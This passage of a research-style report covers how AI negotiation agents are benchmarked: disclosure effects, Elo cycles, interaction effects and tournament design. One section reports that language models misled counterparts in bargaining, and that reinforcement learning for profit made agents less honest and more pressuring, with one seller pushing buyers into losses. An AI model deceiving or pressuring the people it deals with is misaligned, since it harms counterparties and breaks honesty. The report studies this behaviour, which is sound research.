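The effect of disclosure also varied by model. Erdogan and colleagues scored each bargain as 4 × buyer's share × seller's share, which gives 1 for an even split and 0 for no deal. With six messages, revealing the exact limits raised the average score from 0.71 to 0.83 for GPT-6 Sol and lowered it from 0.71 to 0.17 for Grok 4.7, each paired with a copy of itself.

They then tested all six pairings of four models. When the surplus was large, full disclosure lowered the score by 0.13 to 0.28 in the three pairings that included GPT-5.1 and raised it by 0.02 to 0.09 in the other three. GPT-5.1 seems to have had this effect whichever model it was paired with, so the pattern can be explained without an interaction between the paired models. However, each figure is based on only five combinations of cost and value.

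### Lies and who believes them

Deception is a more likely source of interactions. If a seller exaggerates its costs, the lie might raise the price by $10 with a buyer who believes it and have no effect with one who doesn't. An honest seller would get the same price from both. The $10 difference is an interaction because it requires both a deceptive seller and a credulous buyer.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the informed agent's honesty and the uninformed agent's credulity in the negotiations, each from 0 to 4. When only one agent was informed, its honesty averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. The other agent's credulity averaged between 2.2 and 2.7, where 2 means evaluating claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them.

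The measured rate of outright lying depends on the judge. In a sample of 640 negotiations, GPT-5.2 gave 3 percent of its seller ratings a 0, the score for outright lies, and about 78 percent a 1. Claude Fable 5 gave 25 percent a 0. One of the researchers rated 20 negotiations and agreed exactly with Fable on 56 percent of the scores and with GPT-5.2 on 27 percent. The judges agreed that informed agents were generally misleading, but agreed much less about credulity, the other half of the proposed interaction.

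Informed agents still got the smaller share despite misleading the other side. When the researchers repeated the GPT-5.2 negotiations with agents exchanging only prices and no messages, informed sellers did better. The average price was below the even split by 10 percent of the surplus, compared with 18 percent when agents could send messages. Exchanging messages therefore helped the uninformed buyer overall, whatever effect the seller's misleading messages had.

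### Training for profit

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for its own share of the surplus. They trained separate buyers and sellers against an untrained counterpart, using two algorithms, GRPO and CISPO. Under the training conditions, the trained buyers lowered the price by about 45 percent of the surplus, and their honesty rating fell by about 0.35. The trained sellers raised the price by 35 percent with GRPO and 47 percent with CISPO, and their honesty rating fell by 0.44 and 0.72 respectively. The CISPO seller's average price was above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money on average.

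The untrained buyer also behaved differently depending on the seller, although its own model had not changed. Its credulity rating was 0.46 higher with the GRPO seller than with an untrained one, but almost the same with the CISPO seller.

Lies about limits can explain at most part of the trained buyers' price advantage. When the seller did not know the buyer's limit, removing the messages eliminated nearly all of the CISPO buyer's advantage, moving its price from 22 percent of the surplus below the even split to 1 percent below. The GRPO buyer's price stayed at 15 percent below. When both sides knew both limits, removing the messages greatly reduced the advantage of both trained buyers. Lies about limits could not have fooled anyone in that case, so the messages must also have worked in another way, perhaps as pressure.

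When the CISPO seller could not send messages, it kept its prices high but made far fewer deals. In the setting where it did not know the buyer's limit, its deal rate fell from 63 percent with messages to 2.5 percent without them. Its messages seem to have made its extreme offers easier to accept.

Another version learned both roles by bargaining with itself. The researchers tested it as the buyer, as the seller and on both sides, so the results can show whether training one side changes the effect of training the other. When neither side knew the other's limit, the CISPO version lowered the price by 8.7 percent of the surplus as the buyer and raised it by 27.4 percent as the seller. If these effects added, training both sides would raise the price by 18.7 percent of the surplus, and the actual rise was 22.5 percent. The sum was within 4 percentage points of the actual change for both algorithms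 in all four information conditions.

The trained agents' effects on price were therefore nearly additive. The experiment had no sceptical counterpart, so it does not rule out an interaction between deception and credulity. Training raised the buyer's credulity by at most 0.16 when neither side knew the other's limit. A better test would pair honest and deceptive sellers with buyers that the researchers had made more or less trusting.

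### Drift in conversation

Agents may also pick up each other's style. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied this in debates rather than bargaining, with one agent arguing for and one against each of 20 controversial topics. Over 20 turns, two copies of the same model tended to settle into a style typical of that model. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, often commented on the conversation itself.

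The researchers turned each response into a list of numbers and compared where models ended up with a copy and with a different partner. They measured how far each model moved towards its partner's usual style:

pull = distance moved towards the partner's style / distance between the two styles

A pull of 0 means the partner had no effect in that direction, and 1 means the model moved all the way. Claude Haiku had the lowest average pull, at 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, at 0.67. Pull works like *w* in the anchoring equation. So if models really differ this much, the same partner changes some of them more than others, which is an interaction.

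The pull figures may be too high because they come from comparing one conversation with another. If a conversation between two copies of a model is unusual, the model can later seem to move towards its partner when it has only returned to its normal style. Another measure avoids this problem by comparing the distance between two models' final responses with the distance between their usual styles. On this measure, debating each other brought two models 24 percent closer together on average, but the figure ranged from 68 percent for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to slightly below zero for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash.

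In all 17 pairings, the direction of influence fit one ranking, with Claude Haiku first, followed by Qwen 3.5 and GPT-4o mini. The sizes of the differences in influence were less consistent. Claude Haiku's influence on Qwen exceeded Qwen's influence on it by 0.04, and Qwen's advantage over GPT-4o mini was 0.21. If these advantages added up, Claude Haiku's advantage over GPT-4o mini would be 0.25, but it was 0.51. Chance may explain some of that gap.

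Drift probably matters less in short bargains. The models' styles separated gradually over 20 turns, while the agents in the supply-chain experiment usually agreed within about three rounds. An agent can also adopt its counterpart's style without changing what it will pay.

### Knowing that the counterpart is a copy

An agent might treat a copy of itself differently if it knew it was facing one. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested this with a game in which two players each received 10 points a round for 20 rounds and chose how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it evenly, so each point a player contributed lowered their own total by 0.2 points and raised the other player's by 0.8.

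GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3-235B. In each game, the researchers told both models either that their opponent was another AI agent or, falsely, that they were playing against themselves. They also told the models to prioritise either the collective good or their own payoff, or gave them only the rules. In the original version, the researchers repeated the opponent's name every round and asked the models for their reasoning. In a later version, they reworded the instructions and did neither. The table shows how many more points per round each model contributed when told it was playing against itself.

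| Model | Original, both collective | Original, both selfish | Reworded, both collective | Reworded, both selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

In the original version, the models' own names made selfish players more generous and collective players less so. After the rewording, most of these effects disappeared and some reversed. The size and direction of the names' effect therefore depended heavily on how the researchers presented them.

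Ordinary self-pairing is a different test, because the agents share the same habits but the researchers do not tell them that they are facing a copy. In the first two versions of this experiment, each agent faced a different model that was labelled with the agent's own name. A full test would vary both the model and the name to separate the effect of facing similar behaviour from the effect of believing that the opponent is a copy.

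Long and Teplica also ran games between real copies of the same model, but these games also had four players instead of two. When instructed to act collectively, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more if it knew it was playing copies of itself, whereas it had contributed less in the two-player games. A reaction to one's own name would be a true interaction, because it depends on whether the two agents match. It could affect bargaining in a market where agents can see which model they are dealing with, although these experiments had no offers or messages between players.

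## What a single score can and cannot show

An agent may respond to its counterpart's opening price, messages or even name, but a leaderboard reduces all the agent's results to one number. The information lost depends on which counterparts the agent met, which roles it played and what the tournament counted.

### The mix of counterparts

In the example of the hard and soft bargainers, a hard agent gets 0 units from a hard counterpart and 7 from a soft one, while a soft agent gets 3 and 5. If a fraction *h* of the field is hard, the averages are

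hard agent: 0 × *h* + 7 × (1 − *h*) = 7 − 7*h*

soft agent: 3 × *h* + 5 × (1 − *h*) = 5 − 2*h*

The hard agent is ahead when 7 − 7*h* is greater than 5 − 2*h*, which means when *h* is less than 0.4. In a tournament where 20 percent of the counterparts are hard, the hard agent wins by 5.6 to 4.6. If 60 percent are hard, it loses by 2.8 to 3.8, although neither agent has changed. (At exactly 40 percent the two earn the same, which is why users stopped switching at that mix in the equilibrium analysis.)

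Researchers can test how much a ranking depends on the field of opponents by changing that field. *Not Yet* (2026) does this for Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players each spread a fixed number of troops over several battlefields and the larger force wins each one. In the first tournament, people played only against other people. The second added strategies from language models, and the third had equal numbers of human and model strategies. People outperformed the models, and by comparing the three tournaments, researchers can separate that difference in skill from the effect of facing different opponents.

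A buyer's overall score also depends on the mix of goods. As buyers of household goods, DeepSeek-V3 took 35.1 percent of the surplus and GPT-4.1 took 34.1 percent. But when Bergemann and colleagues divided the negotiations into fifths by how much the buyer could afford to pay, GPT-4.1 took a larger share than DeepSeek-V3 in the top two fifths. Gemini 2.5 Flash took 17 percent in the lowest fifth and 30 percent in the highest, while o3 took between 44 and 50 percent in every fifth. Flash's overall share would have been even lower if the catalogue had included more cheap goods.

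### Elo ratings and cycles

Many leaderboards use Elo ratings, which come from chess. If A has a rating of *r*<sub>A</sub> and B has a rating of *r*<sub>B</sub>, then

predicted chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*r*<sub>B</sub> − *r*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

A lead of 100 points gives a predicted chance of 64 percent. After each game the ratings move towards the result:

new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − predicted chance)

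The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* is usually 16 or 32. In bargaining, a win could mean taking more than half of the surplus.

Suppose A beats B 70 percent of the time, B beats C 70 percent of the time, and C beats A 70 percent of the time. Each agent wins 70 percent of its games against one rival and 30 percent against the other, or half overall. Elo ratings settle when each agent's predicted total wins match its actual total, which happens here when all three ratings are equal. The formula then predicts 50 percent for every pairing, which is wrong by 20 percentage points each time. More games don't fix this, because the ratings already match each agent's total wins.

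*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows how to split any table of results like this into a ranked part, which ratings can capture, and a cyclic part, which they can't. The method first converts each win rate *p* into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so that an even match becomes 0 and one side's value is the negative of the other's. It also works directly on leads in surplus, which are easier to follow. Suppose that, averaged over both roles, A leads B by 12 points, B leads C by 12, and A leads C by 6. An agent's rating is its average lead over all three agents, counting 0 against itself. A's rating is therefore (0 + 12 + 6)/3 = 6, B's is 0 and C's is −6. The ranked part of each lead is the difference between the two agents' ratings, and the cyclic part is the rest.

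| Pairing | Actual lead | Ranked part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| B over C | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| C over A | −6 | −12 | 6 |

The cyclic part is an interaction in the form of a loop, in which each agent gains 6 points on the next. But the actual results contain no loop, because A beats both B and C, and B beats C. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) raises this objection to the method, arguing that real games often have a clear order of strength even though the gaps between players do not add up. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) points out that earlier methods can even describe a perfectly ordered game using cyclic parts alone. It proposes a different split, in which an ordered game has no cyclic part. A cyclic part in the original split therefore means that ratings will get the size of some leads wrong, but not necessarily that they will get a winner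 wrong.

Real cycles exist in other games. In one set of Go matches, one version of AlphaGo beat a second version 70 percent of the time, the second version always beat the program Zen, and Zen beat the first version 60 percent of the time. Elo ratings picked the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues gave each program two more numbers to describe its place in a cycle, which identified the right favourite in all three pairings and reduced the total error across eight Go programs from 0.85 to 0.35. Some of that improvement is automatic, because adding numbers to a model almost always improves its fit to existing results.

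Cycles also make ratings depend on how many near-copies of an agent are in the field. If a second copy of C enters the 70 percent cycle, B usually beats both copies and A usually loses to both. B's average win rate rises from 50 to 57 percent and A's falls to 43, so a leaderboard would put B first. A developer that entered several versions of the same model could cause this by accident.

As a remedy, Balduzzi and colleagues suggest Nash averaging, a version of equilibrium scoring in which a copy shares its original's weight, so A, B and C stay tied. But the method assumes that one side's gain is always the other's loss, which doesn't fit bargaining, where both sides lose if talks fail. A firm that knows which agents its suppliers use would do better to weight the results by those suppliers.

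### Looking for cycles among bargaining models

In a large tournament, much of the pattern of results can be cyclic. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) explains that *m* players have *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairings, and that the cyclic part of their results can take up (*m* − 1)(*m* − 2)/2 independent numbers. For PieArena's 13 models, that is 66 of 78. Real results may be less cyclic than these counts allow.

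The three flagship models that Liang and Xu tested show no sign of a cycle. Averaged over both roles, Gemini 3 Pro gets 5.7 points more than an even split against GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 gets 3.7 points more than an even split against Qwen3-Max. If these leads are additive, Gemini should get about 9.3 points more than an even split against Qwen, and it gets 8.9. This is consistent with the 1 percent interaction in the same table.

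The results for the five models that traded household goods also largely rule out a cycle. Averaged over both roles, o3 took 62 percent of the surplus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 59, compared with 46 for GPT-4.1, 42 for DeepSeek-V3 and 41 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The separate buyer and seller effects predict the result of every pairing to within about 4 points, so neither of the top two can have lost to any of the bottom three. The bottom three could form a cycle among themselves, but each would beat the next by only a few points.

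PieArena has more models but far fewer negotiations per pair. Any two models met 36 times, 12 in each exercise. The spread implied by Zhu and colleagues' fitted equation suggests a margin of error of about 6 points for a pair's average share, which is too wide to reveal small cycles.

*Who is a Better Player* (2025) reports cycles among language models that played five board games against each other, and the best model varied from game to game. Games like chess and Gomoku are not bargaining, though, and cycles can easily arise by chance. If three models are equally good and chance decides which of each pair comes out ahead, two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles. Among 13 equal models, about 70 of the 286 groups of three would look like cycles. Showing that a cycle exists therefore takes enough repeated games to confirm that all three leads are real.

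Testing each pair with only one assignment of buyer and seller can create another kind of false cycle. Suppose buyers always get 60 percent of the gains from trade, whichever agents are bargaining. If A buys from B, B buys from C, and C buys from A, each agent appears to beat the next. Testing each pair again with the roles swapped and averaging the two results removes the pattern.

### Buying, selling and creating value

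An agent that takes 60 percent as a buyer and 40 percent as a seller has the same average as one that takes 50 percent in both roles. For someone who only buys, choosing between them on the average could cost 10 points. The three flagships show how large this loss can be. These are average shares of the surplus in percent, over all three counterparts including the model's own copy:

| Model | As buyer | As seller | Average |
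|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.4 | 47.3 | 54.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.1 | 49.6 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 70.6 | 21.1 | 45.9 |

Qwen has the lowest average, but a firm that only buys would get 8 points more from it than from Gemini.

A single score also can't show both how much value an agent creates and how much it claims. Bergemann and colleagues rank models by share of surplus multiplied by deal rate, which sensibly counts failed talks as zero. But a seller that keeps 50 percent of the surplus and closes 80 percent of possible deals scores 40, the same as a seller that keeps 40 percent and closes them all. The first seller's counterparts get 40 percent of the possible surplus and 20 percent is lost, while the second's get 60 percent and none is lost. The seller's owner may not care about the difference today, but a platform that hosts both sides would, as would a firm that wants repeat customers.

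Two scores for each model, one for buying and one for selling, are enough to predict how the surplus is divided when the own effect and the counterpart effect are additive. The test for this measures the gap between two buyers' results against each of two sellers, then subtracts one gap from the other. If the result, called the interaction, is close to zero for every such group of buyers and sellers, the scores can replace the full table, and thirty models need 60 numbers instead of 900. How close it must be depends on the decision. An interaction of 2 points hardly matters when one buyer is 10 points better than another, but it can reverse the choice between two buyers only 1 point apart.

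If two scores are enough, there can also be no cycles once the roles are swapped. A's average over both directions against B is then

50 + ½ × (A's buying and selling scores − B's buying and selling scores)

so the sum of the two scores puts all the models in a single order. Being lopsided, as Qwen is, makes a model a poor choice for one of the roles but cannot by itself produce a cycle.

The same two scores would not be enough for deal rates or loss-making sales, where the interaction was much larger. They also may not carry over to a different kind of negotiation. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026), which repeated an earlier benchmark, found that models' results varied inconsistently from one game to the next. Mistral-Small was competitive in the first two games but did comparatively badly in the third. A score from haggling over second-hand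 goods may therefore be a poor guide for a firm choosing an agent for supply contracts.

### Individual and pair effects among people

To handle the same problem in studies of people, David Kenny and other psychologists developed the social relations model, which splits an outcome into the same three effects. It also treats the people in a study as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much each effect varies across that population. The model measures both general reciprocity, for example whether people who like others tend to be liked, and reciprocity within a pair, for example whether someone who especially likes one person is especially liked in return. When two people haggle over a fixed surplus, reciprocity within the pair is completely negative, because whatever one gains from the match, the other loses.

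WashU's *Twin peeks* (2018) describes how the study of twin negotiators repeated each pairing. The researchers recruited 124 pairs of twins at an annual festival in Twinsburg, Ohio, and had them haggle over fictional used furniture for prizes of $1 to $20. They took four pairs at a time and put one twin from each pair in one tent and the siblings in another. In each tent, two people sold and two bought.

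Each tent therefore produced a two-by-two table of sellers and buyers, and the other tent repeated it. Suppose that in the first tent one seller gets $20 more from Ann than from Bob, while the other gets $10 less. These differences are $30 apart. If the siblings in the second tent also produce a gap of about $30, chance is an unlikely explanation. If the siblings' gap is close to zero on average across many groups, the first result was probably chance.

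Elfenbein and colleagues found that the pairing mattered more than individual differences only for economic results. Individual differences explained more than twice as much of the variation in how people felt about the negotiation as the pairing did. "Maybe there is no one best negotiator," Elfenbein told WashU. The evidence is limited because 124 pairs of twins make only 31 groups of four. Twins also differ from each other, which would tend to hide some of the effects of both individual differences and the pairing.

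WashU also reports that if one twin found an opponent difficult, the other twin found that opponent's sibling difficult. This alone doesn't show that the pairing matters, because it would also happen if some people were difficult for everyone. The evidence for a pairing effect comes from the researchers' full analysis, which first removes each person's general toughness.

Pairings matter much more for people than for the way AI models divide a surplus, and part of the reason may be arithmetic. Suppose the interaction has a variance of 4 in two groups. If the own effects have a variance of 2 in a group of similar people, the interaction is twice as large as the own effects. If the own effects have a variance of 40 in a group of very different models, the interaction is only a tenth as large, although the pairing makes the same difference in dollars in both groups. The models in these tournaments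 include some that give most of the surplus to anyone, and festival visitors may differ from one another much less. Rapport, or a lack of it, may also affect pairs of people but not pairs of models with identical prompts.

Averages can also completely hide an effect that depends on the match. Wilson, DeRue and colleagues (2016), in *Personality Similarity in Negotiations*, found that it matters whether two negotiators are similar, either both high or both low, in agreeableness and extraversion. Suppose a person gets 6 units from a similar counterpart and 4 from a dissimilar one. If half the people in a field are agreeable and half are disagreeable, both types average 5, so a study of averages alone would conclude that agreeableness has no effect. Elfenbein (2021), in *Individual differences in negotiation*, argues that research on personality has produced weak results and that theories of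 negotiation need to include both people. One mechanism Elfenbein proposes is that negotiators choose each other, as the agents did in Anthropic's staff market.

### The cost of testing every pair

Thirty models make 900 ordered pairs of buyer and seller, counting each model paired with a copy of itself. If each pair negotiated 600 times, as in the household-goods experiment, the tournament would need 540,000 negotiations. A smaller tournament could use three of the models as references and test every model against them in both roles, which takes 171 of the 900 pairings. That is enough to estimate a buying score and a selling score for all 30 models, but it can reveal only interactions that involve a reference model.

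Interactions also need more negotiations than own effects do. Take a balanced test with two buyers and two sellers and *n* negotiations in each of the four pairings. If single results have a standard deviation of *σ*, each pairing's average has a variance of *σ*²/*n*. The difference between the two buyers compares one average of two pairings with another, so it has a variance of

(*σ*²/*n*)/2 + (*σ*²/*n*)/2 = *σ*²/*n*

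The interaction is the difference between two differences, so calculating it involves all four averages, and its variance is 4*σ*²/*n*. Measuring it as precisely as a single average therefore requires four times as many negotiations for each average.

Suppose a stronger buyer gains 7.5 points against a weak seller and 2.5 points against a strong one. The average gain and the interaction are then both 5 points. If single deals have a standard deviation of 30 points, which is about right for the flagship models, an experiment needs about 1,130 negotiations for an 80 percent chance of detecting the average gain, and about 4,500 for the same chance of detecting the interaction. Detecting an interaction half as large takes about 18,000. So when a small experiment finds a clear own effect but no significant interaction, the interaction may still be important.

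Comparing many pairs increases the risk of finding differences that are due to chance. The nine designs in the freight-market tournament gave 36 comparisons in each market. If the agents were identical, 36 independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce at least one false difference 84 percent of the time. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues therefore corrected for the number of tests. Without a correction, thirty identical models would give 435 comparisons and, on average, about 22 false differences.

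### What a tournament should publish

The full table is the most useful thing to publish, with buyers as rows and sellers as columns. Each entry should give the average share, the deal rate, the surplus achieved, the number of loss-making deals and the number of negotiations. Users can then calculate an average for the counterparts they expect to meet, and researchers can check for interactions without rerunning the negotiations. Bergemann and colleagues published these results for all 25 of their pairings. If a tournament can't run every pairing, its report should at least give results for each role separately and list the counterparts each model faced.

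A model's results against its own copy should appear in the table but not count toward the headline average. When price is the only issue, a model that bargains with its copy averages exactly 50 percent across the two roles, however good it is. A model that takes 60 percent from each of two rivals would average 60 without its copy and 57 with it. Leaving the copies out can leave two models with single-role averages that cover different counterparts, as happened with Gemini and Qwen, so any two models should be compared over the counterparts both faced.

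A leaderboard should also give each model's result against its worst counterpart. When no profitable deal was possible, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss 2.3 percent of the time on average, but 11.5 percent of the time with o3. A firm using GPT-4.1 to sell in a market where o3 is common should plan for the higher rate, which the average does not show.

An agent's worst result usually makes that pairing look worse than it is, because the lowest score is partly due to bad luck. If 12 counterparts were equally tough and chance typically moved each average by 2 points, the lowest of the 12 averages would be about 3 points below the true figure. The organisers should therefore repeat the worst pairing with new negotiations and publish the second result as well. Detecting rare failures takes especially many negotiations. If two agents make a loss-making deal once in every 100 negotiations, a test of 100 has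 a 37 percent chance of missing the problem, and it takes about 300 to cut that chance to 5 percent.
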